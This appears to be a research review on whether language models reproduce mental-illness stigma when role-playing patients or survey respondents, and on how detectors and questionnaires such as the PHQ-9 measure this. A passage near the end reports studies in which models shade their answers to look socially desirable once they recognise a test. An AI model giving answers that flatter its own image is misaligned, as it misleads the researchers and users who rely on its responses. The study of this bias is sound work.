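# Do language models reproduce stigma when they role-play people with mental illness?

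## What stigma is, and how a language model plays a patient

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write in the voice of almost anyone a user describes. Clinical teachers, software developers and social scientists use them to simulate people with mental illness, such as a patient for a student to interview or a respondent for a depression questionnaire. It is not yet clear whether these simulated people resemble real ones. Models learn from text that people wrote, and much of what people write about mental illness is prejudiced, so a model might reproduce that prejudice when it plays the part. It might also make the opposite mistake and play someone who is unrealistically composed.

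Suppose a language model plays a forty-year-old man who works in a parts warehouse, has had depression since the spring and has missed nine shifts. When a therapist asks how his week went, the model could write his answer in at least four ways.

| Portrayal | The man's answer |
|---|---|
| Stigmatising | "Can't be bothered, so the others do my work. They shouldn't let me near a forklift. I could hurt someone and I wouldn't care." |
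| Stereotyped | "I lie in the dark all day. Everything is grey. I feel hopeless and I can't see the point of anything." |
| Sanitised | "It's been a challenging week, but I'm being kind to myself, and I'm grateful that my team understands." |
| Accurate, of a man who blames himself | "Rang in sick again Tuesday. Said it was my back. My brother does nights with two kids and he copes, so what's my excuse?" |

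The stigmatising answer portrays the man as lazy and dangerous because he is ill, though nothing in his description suggests he is either. The stereotyped answer isn't insulting, and many depressed people would recognise parts of it, but any of them could have given it because it leaves out the warehouse and the missed shifts. The sanitised answer leaves out his resentment and his lie to his manager.

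The accurate answer is hard to classify because its judgement is nearly as harsh as the stigmatising answer's. The man thinks his illness is a poor excuse, but that is his own judgement, and real people in his position make it. Software that counts negative words could easily score the two answers alike. To separate them, a researcher needs a human reference, meaning the real answers, dialogues or posts of comparable people. Even then, a single answer is rarely enough to identify stigma. Some depressed people do lie in the dark all day, but if forty simulated patients with forty different biographies all do so, the model is reproducing a stereotype.

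### Public stigma and self-stigma

The Greeks used the word stigma for signs that they cut or burned into the bodies of slaves, criminals and traitors. In 1963 the sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Stigma*, applied it to any attribute that is "deeply discrediting", one that reduces its bearer in other people's minds from a whole person to a tainted one. He placed mental disorder among the "blemishes of individual character", alongside imprisonment and addiction, because people who learn of such a record infer weak will or dishonesty from it. An attribute is discrediting only in relation to a stereotype of what such a person should be. Goffman quotes, for example, a professional criminal who looked over his shoulder before entering a public library, where a middle-class boy would have walked straight in. A text can therefore describe severe symptoms without stigmatising anyone, because stigma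 depends on what the text implies about the person who has them.

*Public knowledge, stigma, and social acceptance toward mental illness in the Gulf* describes how the psychologist Patrick Corrigan later broke the process into a sequence. The first step is a stereotype, a belief about a group, for example that people with schizophrenia are dangerous. Prejudice follows when somebody accepts the belief and so feels fear or anger. Discrimination is the resulting behaviour, and *Self-Stigma Among People With Mental Health Problems* gives the examples of withholding help and refusing to hire. The difference between the first two steps matters for language models, because any model trained on a wide range of text can state a stereotype when asked without writing a character as though it were true.

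The stereotypes about mental illness that Corrigan describes are mostly unflattering. *Self-Stigma Among People With Mental Health Problems* defines a stereotype more broadly, as a shared belief that generalises about a group's members and neglects the differences among them. The man lying in the dark is a stereotype by this definition, although nobody has demeaned him.

Public stigma consists of the beliefs, feelings and behaviour that other people direct at the mentally ill. Self-stigma arises when a person with an illness applies the same beliefs to themselves and loses self-worth. *Measuring the paradox of self-stigma* illustrates this with the step from "People with mental illness are weak" to "I am a weak person because of my mental illness". Goffman had already explained that this step comes easily because stigmatised people tend to hold the same beliefs about identity as everyone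 around them, and so can see their own failing exactly as others see it. Psychologists have since divided self-stigma into stages, and some researchers now train models on these stages. Structural stigma, which is built into laws and institutions, and associative stigma, which falls on people close to the patient, have little to do with role-play.

Even specialists find it hard to sort real text along these lines. Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, assembled 470 news and Reddit texts that mention one of six conditions. Two professors and two doctoral students who work on stigma labelled them. Their exact agreement on whether a text was stigmatising was 66%, or 0.40 on a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect. Much of the difficulty was in separating texts that display stigma from texts that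 only discuss it, which is close to the difference between the warehouse worker's first and last answers. After discussion, the annotators settled on 87 stigmatising texts, 24 of which involved self-stigma. Incompetence and moral failing each appeared in 14 texts, condescending pity in eight and dangerousness in seven. The team had picked many of the texts deliberately, so these counts don't measure how common each form is online, but they do show that most of the stigmatising texts in this sample did not portray people with mental illness as dangerous.

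Baes and colleagues then gave the same task to language models. Without a definition or rules, GPT-5.5 identified 86% of the stigmatising texts, but only 28% of the texts it flagged were stigmatising by the annotators' standard. Explicit decision rules reduced the over-detection. Classifiers for toxicity, hate speech or negative sentiment detected stigma poorly, since stigma can take the form of polite pity. Researchers who study role-play often use one model to score what another has written. If the scorer is over-sensitive and is used only on simulated patients, it will make stigma seem more common than it is. Scoring human text as well provides a baseline to subtract, though the scorer may still misjudge the two kinds of text differently.

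### How a model comes to play a character

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first, general phase of training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Software then adjusts the numbers to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over the whole body of text, where wₜ is the fragment at position t and p is the model's probability for it. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, a great many facts, and which topics people tend to write about together. If many of the texts that mention schizophrenia are crime reports, the model will give words about violence a higher probability after a mention of schizophrenia. Only experiments can show whether such associations carry over into role-play.

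A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, a second phase of training on requests paired with good answers and usually also on ratings of the model's own answers. Helpful, inoffensive replies get higher ratings. This training discourages open contempt for people with mental illness, but it also rewards calm, articulate and insightful replies, which may make a simulated patient sound more like a counsellor than like someone who has not slept.

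The persona prompt comes last. It describes whom the model should play, and it becomes the beginning of the text that the model continues. This shifts the probabilities of everything after it without changing the numbers set in training. A persona prompt can be very short. *Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024) used as a baseline a two-sentence prompt instructing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to imagine being a patient with a given name and "mental health challenges such as depression and anxiety", and to simulate that patient in a therapy session. The prompt gave no age, job, family or account of what had gone wrong, so the model could fill in these details only with what its training had made probable for a patient of that description.

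The clinicians who tried this prompt complained that the patient was too forthcoming, and one said that the session felt "almost like doing therapy with a therapist". They did not complain of stereotypes, which one would expect from such a bare prompt. The patient's openness is some evidence for the side effect of instruction tuning, although the study did not test the cause.

### Building a fuller patient

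Wang and colleagues wanted to replace the model's guesses with material from clinicians. Their system, Patient-Ψ, is now old, but later researchers still compare their work with it, and its design shows the usual steps clearly. It is for students of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy that works on the links between a person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The students have to learn to reconstruct those links, the patient's "cognitive model", from conversation.

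The team began with transcripts of therapy sessions. GPT-4 Turbo summarised them, and two clinical psychologists took the summaries as inspiration for 106 new, fictional cases. Each case has eight parts:

- relevant history
- core beliefs about oneself and the world
- intermediate beliefs, the rules and assumptions that follow from the core beliefs
- coping strategies
- a situation that sets things off
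- the automatic thoughts that it triggers
- emotions
- behaviour

The warehouse worker's core belief might be "I am a failure", and his intermediate belief might be "if I can't manage a full week, I'm no use to anyone". The situation is a text message from his supervisor. He thinks "they've found out", feels ashamed and puts the phone in a drawer.

The software inserts the case into a long persona prompt. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to let the beliefs guide its answers without naming them, to hesitate as people do, to reveal deeper troubles gradually, and to answer in at most five sentences. It also sets one of six conversational styles: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, prone to tangents, or pleasing. The team derived these styles from interviews with clinicians and trainees. A "pleasing" patient plays down the symptoms and agrees with whatever the therapist suggests.

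A trainee then chooses a style, reads the patient's history and conducts the session by typing. The trainee fills in a version of the cognitive model based on the conversation. When they submit it, the program displays the original next to it, so they can see what they missed without needing a supervisor present.

Twenty practising clinicians compared Patient-Ψ with the two-sentence baseline. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour Patient-Ψ, they gave it an average of 1.3 for overall resemblance to real patients. They judged this from memory of their own patients, without matched transcripts for comparison. Thirteen trainees thought that Patient-Ψ improved their skills and confidence more than the baseline did, but they had only two short sessions with each system, and the team did not measure whether they became better therapists. When Wang and colleagues asked two language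 models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, to judge realism instead, both leaned towards the baseline.

A design like this shifts much of the responsibility for the portrayal from the model to the people who write the cases. Helplessness is among the core beliefs in 94 of the 106 cases and worthlessness in 15. None includes the belief "I don't deserve to live", although the CBT scheme provides for it. Seventeen cases include shame. But none of the eight parts covers what the patient thinks about mental illness or about having one, so self-stigma in the strict sense gets into the prompt only if a case writer puts it among the beliefs or the history. Otherwise the model has to improvise it.

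### Playing the patient and playing the interviewee

In a second kind of role-play, which research often groups with the first, the model plays someone answering questions about an ill person. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *What is Stigma Attributed to?*, collected interviews of this kind with human participants, in which a chatbot asked people about a fictional character with depression. The character comes from a vignette, a short description that gives every participant the same facts. In the version in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), Avery has a job and was recently diagnosed with depression. Avery's work has suffered, and Avery gets irritated with colleagues and can't manage most of the household chores. A researcher can put the same questions to a language model, as a simulated interviewee, and compare its answers with the human ones.

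The theory behind such interviews is Corrigan's attribution model. As *Exploring the Human-LLM Synergy in Advancing Theory-driven Qualitative Analysis* (2024) summarises it, the more people hold someone responsible for their illness, the more likely they are to react with anger or fear and the less likely they are to react with pity. An interviewee who says that Avery should pull themself together is expressing public stigma, whereas a simulated patient who said the same about their own life would be expressing self-stigma.

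Accuracy therefore means something different for each role. Some members of the public do blame Avery, so a simulated sample in which nobody does is inaccurate. Simulated interviewees should express stigma about as often as real people do. A simulated patient should instead be compared with people who have the illness, who may be ashamed, angry, or neither. A model could well be too kind as an interviewee and still play patients as caricatures, so a finding about one role does not carry over to the other.

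### Who uses the simulations

Clinical training is the most developed use. *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* (Li and Lebai Lutfi, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of simulated patients on whom students practise taking a medical history. Eight concerned mental disorders, including depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Evaluations typically involved 10 to 50 students and 3 to 10 experts, and only about 30% of the studies compared the system with anything else. According to *SSR* (Lan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), current simulated patients tend to be either too compliant or resistant all the time, whereas a real patient may talk openly about stress at work and avoid family conflicts out of shame. A student who practises only on such simulated patients gets no practice at noticing when a patient moves from openness to avoidance. If the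 simulated patient is a stigmatising caricature, the student may also come to see real patients that way.

Developers test therapy chatbots on simulated patients because they can run thousands of conversations without exposing real people to a faulty product. Sanitised portrayals do the most harm in this use, because if the simulated patients never lie about their symptoms or lose their temper, a chatbot can pass every test and still respond badly to real users who do.

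Social scientists would like to use simulated interviewees to pilot questionnaires or stand in for participants who are hard to recruit. A model that understates public stigma would make an anti-stigma campaign look unnecessary. One that overstates it would suggest more public hostility than people express, and could lead patients who read the results to expect more rejection than they would meet.

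## Giving models the same interview that people answered

The most direct way to find out whether a simulated interviewee expresses too much or too little stigma is to give a model an interview that people have already answered and compare the answers. Meng and colleagues suggested this at the end of the paper in which they released their interviews. Researchers would have models role-play the participants, then use the human answers to judge how much stigma the models had absorbed. Meng and colleagues did not run the test, and no published study appears to have run it since. However, their interviews are detailed enough to show what the test would involve and how easily its results could mislead.

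### The interview about Avery

Meng and colleagues recruited 684 adults through Prolific and Qualtrics, two online platforms that pay people to take part in research. Each participant spent about 20 minutes typing to a chatbot called Nova. After some small talk about films and parties, Nova told Avery's story a sentence at a time, in a livelier version than the clinical summary, which participants did not see. At a company gathering, a colleague asks Avery about the news, and Avery screams "I hate this conversation!" and runs out. Avery thinks about quitting, and feels alone when friends post pictures of themselves having fun. The story leaves out self-harm and never gives Avery's age or sex. It mentions that Avery gets depressed, but only the clinical summary includes a diagnosis of depression. A model given the summary would therefore have a psychiatric label that the participants never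 saw.

*Exploring the Potential of Human-LLM Synergy in Advancing Qualitative Analysis* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) justifies using a chatbot as the interviewer by citing evidence that people disclose more sensitive information to chatbots than to other people, although they still adjust some answers to look good.

Nova's seven questions come from the Attribution Questionnaire, or AQ-27, a survey that Corrigan built on his attribution model. That model links blame to anger and fear, and those emotions to behaviour. For example, someone who is angry at a sick colleague may avoid the colleague, refuse to help or want them sent away for treatment. The AQ-27 describes a man called Harry and asks about nine reactions to him, such as how angry the respondent would feel. Meng and colleagues merged fear with dangerousness and coercion with segregation, then turned each of the resulting seven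 reactions into a scene from Avery's life.

| What Nova asked | Label for a stigmatising answer | Snippets | Share of all snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Avery's situation mainly the result of Avery's own actions? | Responsibility | 394 | 9.5% |
| Would you be comfortable with Avery as your tenant? | Social distance | 379 | 9.2% |
| Would you feel frightened or threatened on a trip with Avery? | Fear | 367 | 8.9% |
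| Would you be angry if Avery lost their temper and yelled? | Anger | 298 | 7.2% |
| Should Avery leave the neighbourhood and go into hospital? | Coercive segregation | 271 | 6.5% |
| Would you help Avery with work projects? | Helping (withheld) | 158 | 3.8% |
| Do you feel concern and sympathy for Avery? | Pity (absent) | 42 | 1.0% |
| Any of the seven | Non-stigmatising | 2,232 | 53.9% |

Nova asked these questions in random order. If an answer was very short, Nova asked for reasons. Unless the participant had already written at length, it also asked a more specific question, usually about which part of the story had prompted the reaction. Nova then gave a mixed opinion, which the team had scripted. In one interview, it said it would consider working with Avery but might hesitate because the condition could make Avery less reliable. Anyone repeating the interview with a model has to include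 these remarks, because every answer after the first comes right after one of Nova's opinions.

A snippet is the exchange on one question. Asking 684 people seven questions each produced 4,788 snippets. The team kept 4,141 and discarded the rest, about one in seven, because the answers were too thin, irrelevant or unreadable, or because a participant had evidently pasted in text from an AI.

### What counted as stigma

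Two research assistants independently labelled every snippet, under the guidance of a mental-health specialist. They used a codebook of definitions, keywords and rules, which the team had revised until the two agreed reasonably well. They chose the same label for 87% of snippets, and their kappa (κ), which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71. Most disagreements were over whether a snippet contained stigma at all, rather than which kind.

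By these labels, 46% of the snippets are stigmatising. That is a share of answers, not of participants who were hostile to Avery, and it averages over questions that drew very different reactions. Assuming that nearly every label was applied to an answer to the matching question, at least 57% of the answers about responsibility counted as stigmatising, compared with only about 7% of the answers about sympathy. Some of the anger is a reaction to shouting, which many people would also resent in a healthy colleague.

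The codebook is also strict, counting any answer that mixes stigmatising and accepting remarks as stigmatising. One participant thought Avery's own actions had partly caused the situation, but added that "mental issues are never a personal weakness". The annotators still coded the snippet as stigma, in the responsibility category. In other cases the stigma is less obvious. Another participant, asked about sending Avery to hospital, said that this went too far and that people like Avery "need to be taught how to deal with everyday life". The answer opposes coercion and sounds kind, but it implies that Avery, an employed adult, has not learned to cope.

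Under the same rules, it is stigmatising to offer help with conditions, to offer guidance instead of help, or to be extra cautious around Avery. The team illustrates the fear label with a participant who said they would not be frightened. They added that they would have to be more patient with Avery, but that treating such people differently could come across as patronising.

These rules could count the polite answers that chatbots tend to give as stigma. A model playing an interviewee would receive a stigma label if it promised to be especially patient, or if it offered to help but urged Avery to see a professional first. Instruction tuning could therefore raise the score as well as lower it. For the same reason, the 46% is a useful benchmark only for model answers scored with the same codebook.

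### Models as stand-ins for respondents

Other researchers have used the corpus mainly to test or train software that detects stigma. *SSR* cites it but simulates patients instead of interviewees. *PsyInterviewee* (2026) also simulates patients, and tests whether they keep their clinical facts consistent throughout an interview. Researchers have also given models survey questions about stigma, for example in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), but there the models answered as themselves rather than as members of the public.

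The remaining evidence comes from surveys on other subjects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) distinguishes two ways of making a stand-in respondent. One is to give the model background characteristics, such as age, gender and level of education, and ask how a person like that would answer. The other is to give it one person's earlier answers or interviews and have it predict what that individual would say, as a "digital twin". Meng's corpus would support the first method for the 555 participants who gave their age, gender, ethnicity, country and education, and said whether a close friend or relative had experienced mental illness. It might also support a modest form of the second, in which a model reads six of a participant's answers and predicts the seventh.

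Language models have a mixed record as stand-ins for survey respondents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes an early study that reproduced the overall patterns of American political surveys by prompting a model with demographic profiles. It also describes later studies, which found that simulated answers misrepresent the variation within and between groups, and that models' survey answers shift with the order and labelling of the options. According to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), simulated samples can match the human averages but misestimate how much a given characteristic changes people's answers.

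On this test, a language model could match the 46% figure exactly and still be a poor simulation. According to the attribution model, people who blame Avery should also be angrier and less willing to help. If simulated interviewees gave stigmatizing answers to the seven questions at random, the total would look right, but those links between answers would be missing. A fair comparison has to check each question separately, and then look at which answers occur together in the same person.

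The closest study in form is *AI as Respondent*, which had models answer a vignette survey about what makes an ideal family. The models disagreed with one another less than people did, put more weight on harmony and respect, and failed to reproduce a difference between men's and women's answers. If the same thing happened with Avery, the simulated interviewees would give similar, polite answers, and the minority who would refuse to rent to Avery might be missing.

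*Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Models read interviews with real adults, then filled in questionnaires on autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as those people. Their answers followed what each person had said and did not exaggerate the traits into a stereotype, although on attention to detail, one part of the autism questionnaire, they did hardly better than random answers. But these models had each person's own words, and the questions were about that person's traits. A model given only "woman, 45 to 54, Canada" has far less information for predicting whether she would rent a flat to Avery.

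The set-up also affects the result. Cummins (2025) compared 252 ways of configuring simulated respondents, many of them defensible, and found that they differed widely in how well they ranked participants, reproduced the spread of answers and preserved the correlations between scales. One run of the Avery interview with one persona prompt would therefore be weak evidence. A researcher would need to choose a configuration before seeing the results, or report results from many.

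### Why the answers are hard to score

A role-play study could produce tens of thousands of answers in a day, far more than two assistants can label in three months, so researchers would want software to score them. Meng and colleagues tested how well models label text, using 829 snippets they had set aside. The model had to choose among eight labels: the seven stigmas and "non-stigmatising".

Their main measure was macro F1. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. Macro F1 averages F1 over the eight labels with equal weight, so the 42 snippets without pity count as much as the 2,232 harmless ones. GPT-4o scored 0.456 with only the list of labels, 0.576 with one example of each label, and 0.757 with the full codebook. With the codebook, it labeled 83.5% of snippets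 correctly, but its F1 for missing pity was only 0.364. RoBERTa, a smaller model that the team trained on the corpus, had about the same accuracy. The paper also gives RoBERTa a macro F1 of 0.885, but that must be a mistake, because macro F1 cannot exceed the average of macro precision and macro recall, which are 0.747 and 0.766 here.

Meng and colleagues read all 137 snippets that GPT-4o misclassified when given the codebook. Some participants distanced themselves from an opinion by attributing it to others, saying for instance that the neighbours might find Avery's behaviour hard to understand. Some worded advice as compulsion, with phrases like "definitely needs". Others were paternalistic, or played the illness down as something Avery could overcome by wanting to. None of this is rude, and on an automatic measure of toxicity, the snippets in which people withheld help scored no higher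 than the harmless ones.

In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o only had to decide whether a snippet from this corpus contained stigma. When it said yes in English, it was right 94% of the time, but it found only 47% of the stigmatising snippets. Experts had found stigma in about 47% of all the snippets, so these figures imply that GPT-4o flagged about 23%. If a study used GPT-4o to label its simulated interviews but compared the result with the experts' figure for people, it could report that models express half as much stigma as people even when the true rates are the same.

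Newer models can err in the opposite direction, as Baes and colleagues found with their news and Reddit texts. The models tended to mistake any negative or clinical remark for stigma, such as a question about whether cannabis can lead to schizophrenia, and they missed subtler cases, such as a dismissal of ADHD as "an excuse". With explicit decision rules, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged almost exactly as many texts as the human annotators had, but about 60% of its flags were false, and it missed 64% of the stigmatising texts. A detector can therefore produce the right overall rate just because its false alarms and misses happen to be equal in number, and there is no reason to expect the same on another set of texts.

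### Correcting for the detector's errors

If a detector's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the total for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of stigmatising answers it flags (also called recall), and its specificity, which is the share of harmless answers it does not flag. Both come from a calibration set, a batch of answers that people and the detector have each labelled.

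Let θ be the true share of stigmatising answers and p the share that the detector flags. The flags consist of true cases that it caught and harmless answers that it flagged by mistake:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an example with invented numbers, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 18% of the answers that a model gave while playing interviewees. The corrected rate of stigmatising answers is (0.18 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.7, or about 11%. Out of 1,000 answers, roughly 114 would be stigmatising. The detector would flag about 91 of them and about 89 of the 886 harmless ones, so about half of its 180 flags would be false.

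The 11% is the figure to compare with the 46% in the human corpus, because both now estimate what expert annotators would say. Comparing the raw 18% with 46% would mix a detector's count with a human one. The same hypothetical detector would flag about 42% of the participants' answers.

The corrected figure is quite uncertain. Suppose the 18% comes from 1,000 model answers, and the error rates from 100 stigmatising and 100 harmless answers in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 19%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so another 10,000 model answers would hardly narrow the interval, but a few hundred more harmless answers with human labels would narrow it considerably.

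The method can fail when stigma is rare. A detector with a specificity of 0.9 should flag 10% of harmless answers, so if it flags only 6% of all answers, the formula returns a negative rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a case outside mental health in which an automatic checker flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 faults. No correction can recover faults from a count of zero. A researcher could face the same problem with a very polite simulated interviewee whose stigma is all veiled.

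### When the error rates do not carry over

The worked example also assumes that the detector makes the same errors on model answers as on the human answers in its calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of truly stigmatising answers changes, provided that the detector's classification depends only on whether an answer is truly stigmatising. If the style of the text also affects the classification, the correction is no longer guaranteed to be valid.

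Style probably does matter. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) found that text written by language models forms a compact cluster well apart from human writing, which is far more varied. Participants typed things like "I probably not" and "no..", while a model in the same role is likely to write a full, balanced sentence. The answer from the participant who would not rent to Avery, "I don't want trouble", is easy to flag, but a model might express the same refusal as a concern about whether the flat would suit Avery's needs. Sensitivity would then be lower on model text than the human calibration suggested, and the corrected rate would be too low.

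Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this kind of effect on biology questions, where the right answers were not in doubt. Two language models answered the questions and a third marked their answers. The denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 1 for a perfect marker and 0 for one no better than guessing. It was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one case, using one model's error rates to correct another's score made the better model come out worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

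For stigma, the most telling result comes from Baes and colleagues, who trained a detector on Meng's corpus and tested it on their news and Reddit texts. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 31%. Its sensitivity and specificity were both about 0.92 on the interviews. On the new texts, its sensitivity was 0.68, and the published figures imply a specificity of only about 0.22. These add up to less than 1, which makes the formula's denominator negative and the corrected estimate meaningless. Baes and colleagues suspect that the detector had learned superficial cues, such as evaluative talk about mental illness, which are common in the interviews but are weak evidence of stigma elsewhere. Role-played interviews would keep Nova's questions and still be about Avery, so the drop might well be smaller, but nobody has measured it.

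The remedy is to have people label a sample of the model's own answers and calculate the error rates from those. Ideally the annotators would not know which answers came from a model. But Meng's rules required annotators to exclude any snippet that was evidently AI-generated, which, applied literally, would exclude much of what a simulated interviewee wrote.

### What a lower rate would mean

Suppose someone does all this properly and finds that simulated interviewees express stigma in 11% of their answers. The model would have failed to simulate these participants, because its answers express much less stigma toward Avery than theirs did. The low rate also wouldn't show that the model is free of prejudice against people with depression, since training may only have taught it to give answers that look good.

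Models do shade their answers this way. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that models from several companies described themselves as having more attractive personalities once they could identify the questions as a personality test. Rewording the questions made little difference, and the effect was stronger in the larger and newer models of the time. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, found something similar in role-play. Four models answered health questionnaires as "a random member of the public", either one item at a time or with the whole questionnaire in view. Seeing the whole questionnaire made the answers more flattering in 14 of 16 comparisons. GPT-4o's average score on a 27-point depression questionnaire fell from 13.5 to 7.3. O'Malley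 points out that a longer prompt could shift answers for other reasons. The models also date from 2024. Still, Nova asks the same interviewee seven questions about a depressed colleague, which makes the purpose fairly obvious. A researcher could ask each question in a separate conversation and see whether more stigma appears.

People also hide their views. *Deconstructing Depression Stigma* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that those with stigmatising attitudes rarely express them openly, because they want to seem enlightened and caring. The chatbot and the everyday scenes were meant to reduce this restraint but probably did not remove it. The 46% is therefore the right target for a simulated interviewee, because it measures what participants were willing to type to Nova, but it does not measure what they privately believed.

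The participants do not represent the general public either. They had agreed to discuss mental illness, and all spoke English as their first language. Among those who gave details about themselves, about a third lived in the United States and a quarter in the United Kingdom, and 58% had a close friend or relative who had experienced mental illness. To protect people in serious psychological distress, the team sensibly screened them out, but this removed many who might have recognised themselves in Avery. Everyone who remained was talking about someone else, and only about depression. The interviews can therefore test how well a model reproduces public stigma towards a depressed colleague, but not how it would play Avery or talk about a neighbour with schizophrenia.

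The corpus has also been public since 2025, so it may be in the training data of later models. Such a model might match the human answers because it memorized them. The safest check would be a new vignette with new participants.

A different kind of question might show whether a model is unbiased or only polite. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) replaces ratings of single statements with a choice between two equally desirable ones, so a model can't just pick the nicer answer. Its 30 pairs come from a personality inventory. A pair about Avery might be "I would check on Avery every day" and "I would leave Avery to run their own life". Both sound considerate, but a model that chose the first far more often for Avery than for a colleague with a broken leg would show the paternalism that the detectors miss.

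## Symptom questionnaires filled in by simulated patients

Several teams have given simulated patients the questionnaires that real patients fill in, though nobody seems to have given language models the Avery interview. Published data from public health surveys have one row per person, so researchers can compare real and simulated answers item by item without having to judge whether an answer sounds stigmatising.

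Most of this work uses the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. Respondents rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks as 0 (not at all), 1 (several days), 2 (more than half the days) or 3 (nearly every day). The total runs from 0 to 27. Totals of 5 to 9 count as mild depression, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe and 20 or more as severe. A total of 10 is the usual threshold for a possible diagnosis. A shorter version, the PHQ-8, omits the item on self-harm.

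### Three patients with the same total

The total hides which symptoms a person has. The three invented patients below all score 18.

| Symptom | Even patient | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Low mood | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sleep problems | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Tiredness | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Poor appetite or overeating | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Feeling bad about oneself | 2 | 3 | 0 |
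| Poor concentration | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Slowed or restless movement | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The distance between two forms is the sum of the absolute differences on their nine items. Patients A and B differ by 3 points on six items, so the distance between them is 18. The even patient differs from Patient A by 1 point on six items and 2 points on the other three, a distance of 12, and is also 12 away from Patient B. Two copies of the even patient are at distance 0, so a model that always produced the even patient would get the total right but have no variety.

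*The Average Patient* (2026), by researchers at the University of Notre Dame and Simon Fraser University, applies this measure to simulated and real respondents. Its main statistic is the average distance between two forms from the same group with the same total. The totals must match because they limit how much the answers can vary. Only one set of answers adds up to 27, for instance, so a model that made everyone extremely ill would look uniform for that reason alone. When the totals match, two forms can differ only in how the points are spread across the questions.

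### Why a model might produce the even patient

The researchers hypothesized that if a model has no information about a patient beyond the persona prompt, it will answer each item at the level typical of the named condition and severity. All nine PHQ-9 items are core symptoms of depression, so it would score every item 1 for mild depression, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. The totals would be 9, 18 and 27. The moderate band ends at 14, so a patient meant to be moderately depressed would score as moderately severe.

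Under the hypothesis, any one answer has a small probability, ε, of departing from the typical level. If ε is 0.05, at least 1 − 9 × 0.05 = 55% of the forms a model fills in for the same persona will be identical.

A second piece of theory, which the paper calls an information budget, limits how varied simulated patients can be. It measures variety by entropy, in bits. A fair choice between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair choice among four has 2 bits, and an answer that never changes has none. The budget is

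H(X) ≤ I(Π; X) + Σₖ H(Xₖ | Π)

Here X is a completed form, Xₖ is the answer to item k, and Π is the persona prompt. H(X) measures the variety among all the forms. I(Π; X) measures how much information the persona gives about the answers, and the last term adds up the randomness left in each answer once the persona is fixed. Simulated patients can therefore differ only because their personas differ in ways that affect the answers, or because the model answers partly at random.

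A prompt that names one of four severity levels gives the model at most 2 bits of information about the client. A prompt that contains one of 400 different client descriptions could give it up to 8.6 bits, enough for every client to answer differently, but only if the model uses the description.

The models' answers showed little randomness. Averaged over items, the entropy of a single answer was 0.29 to 0.73 bits, depending on the model, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits for real respondents with the same totals. Over nine items, a model playing one persona could therefore produce effectively at most 6 to 97 different completed questionnaires, compared with about 1,300 to 12,500 for real respondents.

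The hypothesis holds only approximately, though the models fit it more closely than people do. In the ten models whose answer probabilities the team could read, the most likely answer matched the predicted level on 63 to 85% of items, compared with 48 to 56% for real respondents with matching totals.

### What the models answered

The team tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none of the strongest models now available. The persona prompt was a single line, such as "You are a person living with moderately severe depression." Each model filled in each questionnaire 100 times at each of four severities. Half of those prompts included a warning that such questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration.

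The forms filled in by real people came from eight samples. The largest PHQ-9 sample was NHANES, an American health survey, with 41,714 adults. The other samples supplied a second set of PHQ-9 forms and seven more questionnaires, on anxiety, general distress, bodily symptoms, obsessions and compulsions, post-traumatic stress (two) and eating disorders.

At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, real respondents answered "not at all" 10 to 15% of the time, while the models did so 0 to 4.5% of the time. At least 99% of each model's simulated patients had all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47 to 62% of real respondents with the same totals. Two forms from the same model were 3.0 to 8.6 times closer together than two real forms. Across all the questionnaires for which the team could estimate this ratio, it ranged from 1.5, for some models on post-traumatic symptoms, to 11, for GPT-5.2 on the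 PHQ-9.

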